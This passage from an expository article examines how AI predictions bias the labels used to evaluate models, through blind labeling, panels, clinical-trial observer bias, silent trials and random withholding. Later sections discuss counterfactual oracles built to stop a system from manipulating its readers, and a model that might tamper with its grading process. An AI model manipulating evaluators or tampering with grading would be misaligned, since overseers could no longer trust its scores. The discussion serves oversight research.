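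The equal numbers of right and wrong answers matter. If 180 of the 200 answers were right, the persuasive explanation would raise the share of correct verdicts from 60% to 68%, because agreeing with a mostly correct model is usually correct. Acceptance of wrong answers would still rise from 40% to 50%, so that figure is safer to report separately. Hurried blind labels would not work as the reference either, because a labeler who noticed a fracture that everyone else had missed would be marked wrong.

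The same comparison works for a model before and after training. If approval rises because the answers have improved, the model's accuracy on blind labels rises too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while accuracy against the independent answers hardly changed, and people accepted many more wrong answers. By this test, training mostly made the models more persuasive.

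An opposing argument may make explanations more helpful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied language models that judged the answers of stronger ones, sometimes after a critic had responded. The judges mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, which accounted for at least 70% of their errors in 14 of the 20 combinations examined. These errors matter most for training because they reward wrong solutions. The critics helped but were far from reliable, since they also endorsed some wrong answers and sometimes invented objections to right ones.

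## Blind labeling and independent adjudication

The most direct way to keep a model's prediction from influencing a label is to hide the prediction from the labeler. Several methods do this, and they differ in cost and in which labels they protect.

### Four designs

In fully blind labeling, the labeler sees the scan or document but nothing from the model. Developers can use the labels for both training and testing, as long as the model has not influenced the case material either. The project pays for a full reading of every case, and the labeler gets no help with the hard ones.

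In a judgment-first design, the software locks the labeler's answer before showing the model's prediction. The labeler may then revise the answer, and the project stores both versions. The first is a blind label, suitable for testing. The second is a confirmed label, which may be more accurate but is risky to retrain on. Comparing the two also gives an estimate of the adoption rate, though it will be slightly high if some labelers would have changed their answers on a second look without seeing the prediction.

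On a panel, three or more people each record an answer before seeing the others', then vote or discuss. The independent first round stops one confident reader from setting everyone's answer. The final label is blind if nobody on the panel has seen the model's prediction, but a member who has seen it can pass its influence on to the rest during discussion.

An adjudicator can also settle disputes without knowing where each answer came from. She might see "pneumonia" and "heart failure" beside a chest X-ray, one from a doctor and one from the model. She can't favor or discount an answer because the model gave it. But the model's prediction is still one of the two answers she sees, and she may fail to consider a third. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, where the options are the same whatever the model predicted. The larger problem is that she reviews only disputes, so she never sees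 the errors that the doctor and the model share, as in discrepant analysis.

Suppose a project has 1,000 cases, the labeler and model disagree on 200, and a panel of three would also split on 200.

| Design | Work required | Suitable for testing? | Suitable for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully blind labeling | 1,000 readings | Yes | Yes |
| Judgment first | 1,000 readings and 200 second looks | First answers only | Yes, but revised answers may carry over the model's errors |
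| Panel of three, blind to the model | 3,000 readings and 200 discussions | Yes | Yes, but expensive |
| Adjudicator who doesn't know the sources | 1,000 readings and 200 adjudications | Only if she also reviews a sample of the agreements | Yes, but shared errors remain |

### Asking for a judgment first

People can still move toward a model's prediction after committing to their own answer. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made one estimate alone and a second with an AI's recommendation. The second estimates depended almost as much on the recommendation as on the expert's own first estimate. The experts moved toward the recommendation whether or not this improved their answer.

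Suppose an expert estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, then sees the AI's estimate of 60%. If she gives both numbers equal weight, her second estimate is 40%. A project that stores only the second estimate loses her blind label of 20%.

A labeler who knows that a prediction is coming may take less care over the first answer. After many cases, the labeler's unaided judgment may also drift toward the model's, as happened when people judged faces alongside a biased AI.

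*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that blind labeling leaves experts without support, and notes that annotators' standards can shift as they work. It proposes that experts list the information a good answer should contain and a language model then check which answers contain it. This way, no AI verdict influences the experts when they decide what matters. But the language model produces the final label, and it may make the same errors as the model under evaluation.

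Another compromise is to show labelers the basis for the model's prediction but not the prediction itself. For example, they might see a heatmap without a probability. The resulting label is not strictly blind, because the heatmap is derived from the prediction, and a bright spot over one part of a lung gives a radiologist a good idea of what the model predicted.

### Evidence from clinical trials

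Some of the best evidence on what blinding achieves comes from randomized trials in which two people assessed the same patients, one who knew which treatment each patient had received and one who didn't.

In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) analyzed 21 randomized trials with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they divided the treatment's odds ratio based on the unblinded assessor's judgments by the one based on the blinded assessor's. A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessor. The pooled ratio was 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96.

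A small number of biased judgments produced this difference. In the typical trial, changing the unblinded assessor's verdict on 3% of patients would have removed it. Suppose a trial has 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and the blinded assessor counts 20 treatment failures in the first group and 30 in the second. The odds ratio for failure is (20/80) / (30/70) = 0.58. The unblinded assessor agrees, except that she counts six of the 20 failures in the treated group as successes. Her odds ratio is (14/86) / (30/70) = 0.38, about 35% lower, although the two assessors agree on 97% of patients.

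In the real trials, the assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so many of their disagreements must have cancelled out. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who got the experimental treatment, and 18% fewer among controls.

The effect varied between trials, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4, and an I² of 45% suggests that nearly half of this variation was not due to chance. The pooled ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but this trend was not statistically significant. In many trials, the two assessors also differed in other ways. For example, one might examine a wound in person while the other looked at a photograph.

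The same group found a similar bias for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles or of Parkinson's disease. Across the 16 trials in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), unblinded assessors overstated the treatment effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% (14% to 230%). For outcomes measured as the time until an event, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a ratio of hazard ratios of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), which again indicates more favorable results without blinding.

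Later research has given less consistent results. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three reviews of trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and also pooled comparisons between different trials. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded trials with unblinded ones on the same question.

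| Comparison | Analysis | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients | Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Same patients | Pitre and colleagues, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Different trials | Pitre and colleagues, 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Different trials, subjective outcomes | Moustgaard and colleagues, 46 meta-analyses | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |

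*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also compared different trials and found no average effect of unblinded assessors on the reported harms of drugs (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07).

As with diagnostic studies, comparisons on the same patients deserve more weight. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between blinded and unblinded trials might explain their result, and recommend that trials continue to use blinding. But the trials with two assessors are unusual. Fifteen of the 21 in the 2012 analysis tested surgery or another procedure, where the unblinded assessor may have had strong hopes for the treatment.

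The trials are good evidence that blinding can matter when labels require judgment, but they can't be used to estimate how often labelers adopt a model's prediction. An assessor who knows the treatment has an expectation about a whole group of patients, while a labeler who sees a prediction gets a specific answer for each case.

### Panels that vote before they talk

Blinding removes the model's influence but not the labeler's own mistakes. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examines how panels can reduce these mistakes. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

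Individual specialists had detected 74% to 82% of the cases that this consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their first grades detected 88.1%, and the discussion added the remaining 11.9%. Common problems included missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and specks of dust on the lens that looked like disease.

These figures assume that the discussion led to the right answer. A persuasive specialist could have talked the other two into a mistake, and a mistake that all three made at the start would have gone uncorrected, because they discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed with one another. But that selection did not depend on whether they disagreed with the model, so the procedure does not favor the model in the way that discrepant analysis does.

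*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a second panel would reach the same answers. Two separate groups of radiologists labeled 1,100 chest X-rays, and three readers from each group labeled each image. The readers first worked alone, then exchanged anonymous comments online. The table shows agreement between the two groups on a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect agreement).

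| Finding | One reader from each group | Majority votes | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Agreement between separate panels is better evidence of quality than agreement within one, since people who have just discussed a case can agree because they influenced one another. The best procedure depended on the type of finding. Discussion helped with fractures, which readers often overlooked but accepted once a colleague pointed them out. It did not help with nodules, where readers disagreed about whether a faint spot was real.

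Discussion adds to the labeling work. Two rounds settled 88% of disagreements, but a panel could need up to nine readings of a single image. Online discussion is easier to arrange, and Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that remote panels agreed closely with a panel that met in person.

Adjudicated labels are not necessarily independent of the model. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* evaluated an algorithm in a national screening program, with retina specialists as adjudicators. For photographs that the specialists did not adjudicate, the reference was the grade on which the algorithm and the regional grader agreed, so the algorithm was automatically counted as correct.

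### When the case file contains the prediction's effects

Blinding stops the prediction from directly influencing the labeler's judgment, but the prediction may still have shaped the file that the labeler reads. The file may include an AI-drafted report, a diagnosis that a colleague made after seeing the model's output, or a test ordered because of an alert.

Suppose a blinded doctor reads patients' files and decides who had sepsis. She says yes for 60% of files in which a ward doctor wrote "possible sepsis" and for 30% of otherwise similar files without that phrase. Ward doctors write the phrase for 20% of patients without an alert and for 70% of patients with one.

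| | Chance that the blinded doctor says yes |
|---|---|
| No alert | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36% |
| Alert | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% |

The label depends on the prediction even though the labeler never sees it. A project could give her only the material recorded before the first alert, but this would remove later evidence she might need. Running the model silently, so that the ward doesn't see its predictions either, would be safer.

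Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which a blinded committee reviewed the judgments of unblinded clinicians, because such committees often know what the clinicians decided or review only the patients whom the clinicians had counted as having the event under study.

Blinding can also fail during the assessment. A patient may mention her treatment to the assessor, and an X-ray may show an implant that only one group received. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported blinding, but five did not explain how they had maintained it.

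### Annotators who consult a language model

An annotator who works online can also break the blinding deliberately by pasting the question into a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to summarize texts. A project that is testing the same chatbot may then be grading it against its own answers.

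Software that detects AI writing is little use when the answer is a click on "toxic" or "not toxic". Zhang and colleagues instead adapted *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score workers by comparing their answers with one another rather than with correct answers. In the usual version, a worker scores well by agreeing with another worker more often on the same question than on different questions. Careful workers score well because they respond to the same material, but two people who copy the same chatbot also score well.

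The adapted method has four steps:

1. The project gets its own answers from a language model.
2. It groups the questions by the model's answer.
3. Within each group, it measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same question.
4. It subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to another question in the group.

Suppose the model calls 100 comments harmless, but 20 are offensive. Two careful workers each judge 90% correctly and make independent mistakes, so they agree on 82% of the comments. Each calls 26% of the comments offensive, so if they judged different comments, their answers would match 62% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. A worker who copies the model calls all 100 harmless. She matches a careful colleague 74% of the time whether they judge the same comment or different ones, so her score is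 zero.

The method assumes that careful answers and chatbot answers are related only through the truth, and that the questions are statistically alike. To guard against every way of cheating, it also needs the project's own model answers to account for nearly everything that copied answers reveal about the truth or about one another. When Zhang and colleagues tested that condition on real labels, it failed. Even two sets of answers from the same model remained related after the researchers accounted for a third set.

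A weaker condition usually held as long as the project and the cheaters used the same model. It requires that, after the project accounts for its own model's answers, careful workers' answers are more closely related to one another than copied answers are to each other or to careful ones. This is enough to handle people who copy or guess on some questions and work honestly on the others. The method is less suited to finding people who anchor, because the condition isn't enough for someone who forms an opinion, looks at the chatbot's answer and then combines the two.

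To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. When the cheaters copied GPT-4's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, the method distinguished them from real workers with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.70 for the usual version. For labels of hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02. Some real workers scored lower than the average cheater, so a low score is a reason to look more closely at a worker, not proof of cheating.

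The tests used GPT-4 and four older or smaller models. The method depends on careful people sharing something that the models lack, and this may be less true of the models available in late 2026.

### Assisted training labels and blind test labels

Blind labels are expensive, so many projects use them only for the test set. Some mistakes in the training labels may be tolerable if the test labels are independent enough to show how they affect the model. The retinal project by Krause and colleagues divided its labels in a similar way, although the cheaper ones came from ordinary graders and not from a model. It trained on more than 1.6 million photographs with those labels and reserved the specialists' consensus for 3,737 tuning photographs and 1,958 test photographs.

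*A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* (Rojas-Pizarro, Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,246 outlined tumors and enlarged lymph nodes in scans of 22 cancer patients. For the 14 training patients, a trainee radiologist drew a box around each tumor and a model called MedSAM proposed an outline. Trainees corrected the outline, and experienced radiologists finalized it. The researchers retrained MedSAM after each batch, so outlines it had helped to produce influenced its next proposals. For the eight test patients, two experienced radiologists drew every outline from scratch and resolved their differences by consensus.

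The researchers scored MedSAM with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 88, the score is 2 × 88 / 200 = 0.88. On the test patients, MedSAM's average rose from 0.84 before retraining to 0.88 after the first round, then stayed there. Since the test outlines were drawn without MedSAM, radiologists' deference to it can't explain the improvement.

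The scores may still be too high for other reasons. The researchers also used the test set to choose which retrained versions to keep, which favors versions that happened to do well on those eight patients. During testing, they gave MedSAM a box fitted exactly around each radiologist's outline, so the label influenced the prediction. The score therefore measures how well MedSAM outlines a tumor when given its position and size, not whether it can find one.

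The paper's abstract describes all 1,246 outlines as manual, but those for the training patients started as MedSAM's proposals. Anyone who reuses the dataset needs to keep the two parts separate, because testing MedSAM or a similar model on the training patients would compare it with outlines based on MedSAM's own output.

*A method for rapid machine learning development for data mining with doctor-in-the-loop* (Bull, Honan and colleagues, 2023) used the same split for text. In about two hours, doctors trained a model to find strokes in death certificates by confirming or correcting its predictions. Two specialists then labeled a validation set without seeing the model's predictions, and the model matched 94.7% of their labels.

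The validation labels were blind, but the researchers used the model's predictions to choose which certificates the specialists read, taking 50 from each of its three categories (ischemic stroke, hemorrhagic stroke and no stroke). Of the 50 that the model had classified as hemorrhagic, the specialists gave 43 the same label. This 86% is a positive predictive value, because the 50 are the cases the model flagged, although the paper lists it as sensitivity. The sample is too small to estimate sensitivity well. The specialists found no strokes in the 50 certificates classified as "no stroke", but that would happen about 60% of the time even if 1% of such certificates were missed strokes.

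### What guidelines ask

STARD, the reporting checklist that STARD-AI extends to artificial intelligence, includes an item on whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the index test's results. The item covers only disclosure, so a study in which radiologists saw the model's output can comply by reporting that they did.

PROBAST, which PROBAST+AI updates, is a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. One of its questions is whether researchers determined the outcome without knowing the predictors (the model's inputs). Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than hiding the model's prediction, and it is impossible to meet for some image labels. If the input is a mammogram, a radiologist can't label it without seeing the predictor. For such labels, it makes more sense to ask whether the radiologist saw the model's output.

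The US FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests rejects discrepant resolution and also advises manufacturers not to compare a new test with a combined result that includes the new test's own outcome. This advice addresses incorporation bias but not diagnostic review bias.

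## Outside sources and hidden predictions

A project can also take its labels from an outside source whose staff play no part in evaluating the model, such as a pathology laboratory, a death register or a statistics office. These labels are often more accurate than one expert's opinion. But they can still depend on the model's prediction, because most outside sources involve a human decision that the prediction could have influenced.

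### The human step in each source

Pathologists can examine tissue only if someone has decided to remove it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) gives figures that suggest this decision can greatly change the mix of cases they see. Of 1,611 lesions around the roots of teeth, 5.6% had a cause other than disease inside the tooth. In a series of 236 surgical biopsies, the share was 42.4%, presumably because surgeons mostly remove tissue from unusual lesions. If a model's output helps surgeons choose which lesions to biopsy, it affects which cases have tissue labels.

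Whether bacteria grow in a laboratory culture doesn't depend on what anyone expects. But a clinician has to order the culture, and antibiotics given beforehand can stop the bacteria from growing. An alert could therefore lead to a positive culture that nobody would otherwise have ordered, or prompt early treatment that makes a culture negative when it would have been positive.

The date in a death register leaves little room for judgment, but the cause of death leaves more because a doctor decides what to write, often without an autopsy. A doctor who remembers a model's warning about a stroke may be more likely to write "stroke" on the certificate.

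Forecasters can't easily change official statistics such as the unemployment rate. But statisticians often publish a first estimate before all the data have arrived and revise it later. A statistician who knows what forecasters expect may check a surprising figure more carefully than an expected one. If money depends on the figure, the people who can revise it may also come under pressure, as reporters can when their articles are used to settle bets.

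A model's prediction can affect a label even when the label comes from a perfectly accurate instrument, because people decide when to use the instrument. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low in 10% of readings, and the label is positive if any reading that day is low. If the readings are independent, the chance of a positive label is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four readings. If an alert from the model leads nurses to take 12 readings, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%, although the patient is no sicker.

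### An audit of dental AI

Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect it and recorded where each study's labels came from.

| Source of the labels | Studies |
|---|---|
| An expert's reading of the same image the model analyzed | 33 |
| A three-dimensional scan, used to check a flat X-ray | 5 |
| Tissue analysis | 1 |
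| The outcome of treatment years later | 2 |
| The same image combined with other information | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Only the six studies that used a three-dimensional scan or tissue analysis had an independent reference suited to detecting disease present at the time. The two that used later outcomes tested prognosis. The search was not exhaustive, so these counts may not hold for dental AI beyond the 44 studies.

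The audit found no study that described using the model's output to produce the labels. As far as the published methods show, q was therefore flat in these studies, and blinding the experts would have changed nothing. But the expert and the model relied on the same image, so both would miss a lesion that the image didn't show.

Ordinary dental X-rays fail to show many lesions. In jaws from human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray detected 27% of the cases confirmed by tissue analysis, while readers of three-dimensional scans detected 89%. Suppose a model flags 90% of the lesions that an X-ray reader marks and 2% of the sites that the reader calls healthy. If the model flags the lesions that readers miss no more often than healthy sites, its sensitivity to the disease is

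0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.02 = 26%.

Comparing a model with readers' labels can't show whether it detects lesions that the readers missed. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% when researchers compared it with readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when others compared it with blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in their patients and design, so the source of the labels may explain only part of the gap.

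### Cancers found between screenings

In breast screening, researchers can count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Symptoms usually lead to these diagnoses, so they do not depend on a radiologist or a model noticing anything on a mammogram.

The main outcome of the Swedish MASAI trial was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results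 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

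The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity depends more on the radiologists, because it is the number of cancers they found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Chance may explain some of that difference. Without AI support, the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all.

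If the radiologists in the standard group had found 65 more cancers of this kind and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have been 327/420 = 77.9% instead of 73.8%. That increase is about three fifths of the difference in sensitivity between the groups.

The number of interval cancers also depends on the radiologists, because a cancer belongs in that category only if they did not detect it at screening. The number is a good measure of how well radiologists and software work together, which is what the trial was meant to test, but it can't be used to score the software alone. When the software's mark helped a radiologist find a cancer, that cancer could no longer become an interval cancer, so the software's own misses are probably overrepresented among the 82 interval cancers. Running the software on stored mammograms from the standard group would avoid this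 problem, because nobody in that group had acted on its predictions.

Deciding whether an interval cancer resulted from a mistake in reading the screening mammogram requires another human judgment. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms from 119 such cases. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31.1%). That figure could still be too high if knowing that a cancer followed made them more inclined to see signs of it.

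How much a model seems to improve can depend on which cancers researchers count. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the newer version scored 44.5% this way and the older one 45.0%. An evaluation that counted only the cancers radiologists had found at screening would have shown a clear improvement.

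Few AI medical devices undergo trials like MASAI. According to HealthDay (2026), the FDA had authorized 1,357 such devices by December 2025, and researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial.

### Silent running

Silent running hides a model's predictions, so they can't change the evidence behind a label or the event it records, as they still can when labels come from an outside source. At a children's hospital, for example, a model predicted how long each of 1,052 patients would stay, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compared the predictions with the actual stays. Doctors still decided when to discharge each child, but the predictions could not have influenced those decisions.

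Silent running can also reveal ordinary failures before they harm anyone. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

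The main drawback is that patients get no benefit from the model during the trial, which could be long if the label is a cancer diagnosis within three years. The hospital also has to connect the software to live data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that a US ethics board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

Predictions in a silent trial can influence care if the person running the trial also treats the patients. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a nurse practitioner who oversaw a silent model for assessing kidney ultrasounds gradually learned to anticipate its output. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%, according to the hospital's *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. The researchers attribute the change to her exposure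 to the model, although with only one clinician it is hard to rule out growing experience as the cause. Fewer scans may well have been good for the children, but if the scans also supplied the labels, the model would have influenced which children had labels, even though no predictions were shown during care.

Hiding the software's predictions from radiologists does not remove its influence if it can still trigger further review. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high enough AI score still went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it, so the AI influenced which women might get further tests.

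The opposite gap arises when clinicians can't see the predictions but the labelers can. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a British evaluation of chest X-ray software in which the outputs stayed hidden during care and reviewers examined them afterward. Any labels supplied by such a review are confirmed labels. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 silent trials and found that most reported accuracy measures, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what was clinically true at the site.

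### Withholding predictions at random

Once a model is in use, developers can keep collecting independent labels by hiding its predictions in a random share of cases. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining models only on these cases. Its main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors can give women with high scores aspirin to lower their risk, so a model retrained on everyone would underestimate these women's risk without treatment.

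Withholding a woman's score puts her at a disadvantage, because her doctor has less information when deciding whether she needs aspirin. But withholding too few scores makes the next version of the model less accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that, for 400,000 pregnancies over five years, withholding 10,271 scores (2.6%) would lead to the fewest cases of pre-eclampsia. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 against 8,172), so the exact number seems to matter little. Both estimates relied partly on synthetic data.

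Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding predictions is often the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to a small group, while the alternatives make predictions worse for the whole population. Their argument is persuasive when the score offers each patient a small benefit. It is harder to defend for a tool like a sepsis alert, where hiding a prediction could lead to a patient's death within days and the benefit goes to future patients.

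They also warn that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, but 50 have a risk of 40% and 50 have a risk of 20%, and doctors can tell the two groups apart by examination. If the doctors treat the higher-risk 50, a model retrained on the untreated patients will predict a risk of 20% for the whole group.

Companies that block suspicious payments have a similar problem, because they never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes adding randomness to such decisions at the payments company Stripe. Suppose a model flags 10,000 payments and the company lets a random 500 through, of which 300 turn out to be fraudulent. The model's estimated PPV is 60%, but the company had to let 300 frauds go through to measure it.

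The cases where predictions are hidden have to be chosen at random, because people would otherwise tend to hide them where it seemed safest. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and 80% of cases are easy. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but if doctors agree to hide its predictions only on easy cases, it will appear to be 95%.

The model should also be unable to predict which cases will be scored. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano recommends choosing those cases only after the model has answered. If the model can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently on the scored cases, so good performance on them is evidence about the others.

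Withholding predictions at random leaves two practical problems. A clinician who sees no alert may assume that the model predicted low risk, so a withheld case needs a notice that no prediction is available. Clinicians may also carry habits from assisted cases into unassisted ones. Sánchez reports that doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. Labels from withheld cases are independent of the prediction for each patient, but if using the AI caused that fall, they are not the labels that doctors would have given before the AI arrived.

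### Scoring only unread answers

The proposal by Armstrong and O'Rourke applies random withholding to a system that might deliberately try to manipulate its readers. It works as follows:

1. The system answers a question.
2. A random draw determines whether anyone will read the answer.
3. If people will read it, the system shuts down with a reward of zero before they do.
4. If nobody will read it, an automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the system with a proper scoring rule.

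The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is the scoring rule. An answer gets no reward for influencing its readers. In the earlier example, where labelers move 40% of the way toward a prediction, the best expected score came from exaggerating to 0.8, but if only unread answers count, the best prediction is the labelers' blind rate of 0.6.

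If the draw hides one answer in 100, people go without that answer and the system learns nothing from the other 99. The method also works only for questions that someone can settle without seeing the system's answer. For instance, to score a hidden prediction about whether a new drug works, someone still has to test the drug.

A second forecasting system can influence the outcome even when the first system's prediction is hidden. Suppose two systems answer the same question and each independently hides one answer in 100. When the first system's answer is hidden, people still see the second's 99% of the time and may act on it. If they do, the first system is rewarded for predicting a world that the second has influenced. Using the same random draw for both systems would avoid this by hiding both answers at once, but their operators would have to cooperate.

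Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, notes that the proposal is close to ordinary training on labels made without the model's influence. The labelers may see the question but not the model's answer. He also lists dangers that the proposal doesn't remove, such as a hostile group taking over the source of the labels. In the comments, Alex Turner objects that the grading process is itself a physical system that a capable model might tamper with. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later variant that hides answers only in a simulated world the system uses for planning. That could let people see the answers that would otherwise be hidden from them, but the results would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

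### Which remedies close which routes

The table assumes that each remedy is used alone and works as intended.

| Remedy | Judgment route | Evidence route | Event route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labeling | Closed: the labeler has no prediction to follow | Open: an alert may have prompted the tests in the file | Open: clinicians may have acted on the prediction |
| Adjudication | Closed only if adjudicators can't see or infer the prediction | Open: the file is the same, and reviewing only disagreements leaves shared errors in place | Open: adjudicators see the patient only after any treatment |
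| Outside source | Closed if the person who makes the record hasn't seen the prediction | Open unless everyone gets the same test regardless of the prediction | Open: the source is accurate about an outcome that the prediction may have changed |
| Silent running | Closed if the prediction is also hidden from labelers | Closed: nobody orders a test because of it | Closed: nobody treats a patient because of it |
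| Random withholding | Closed for withheld cases if labelers can't see the prediction later | Closed for withheld cases, open for the rest | Closed for withheld cases, open for the rest |

A project restores offline conditions only if it closes all three routes. It can do so through silent running with blind labelers, or through random withholding if it scores only the withheld cases and keeps their labelers blind. In both designs, an outside source can make the labels more accurate, but it can't replace hiding the prediction from the people who might act on it.

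Suppose a widely read model gives a bank an 80% chance of failing within a month. Depositors see the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. An official who has never heard of the model correctly adds the bank to the regulator's official list of failed banks. The forecast gets a good score, but the list can't show whether the bank would have survived if nobody had read the forecast.
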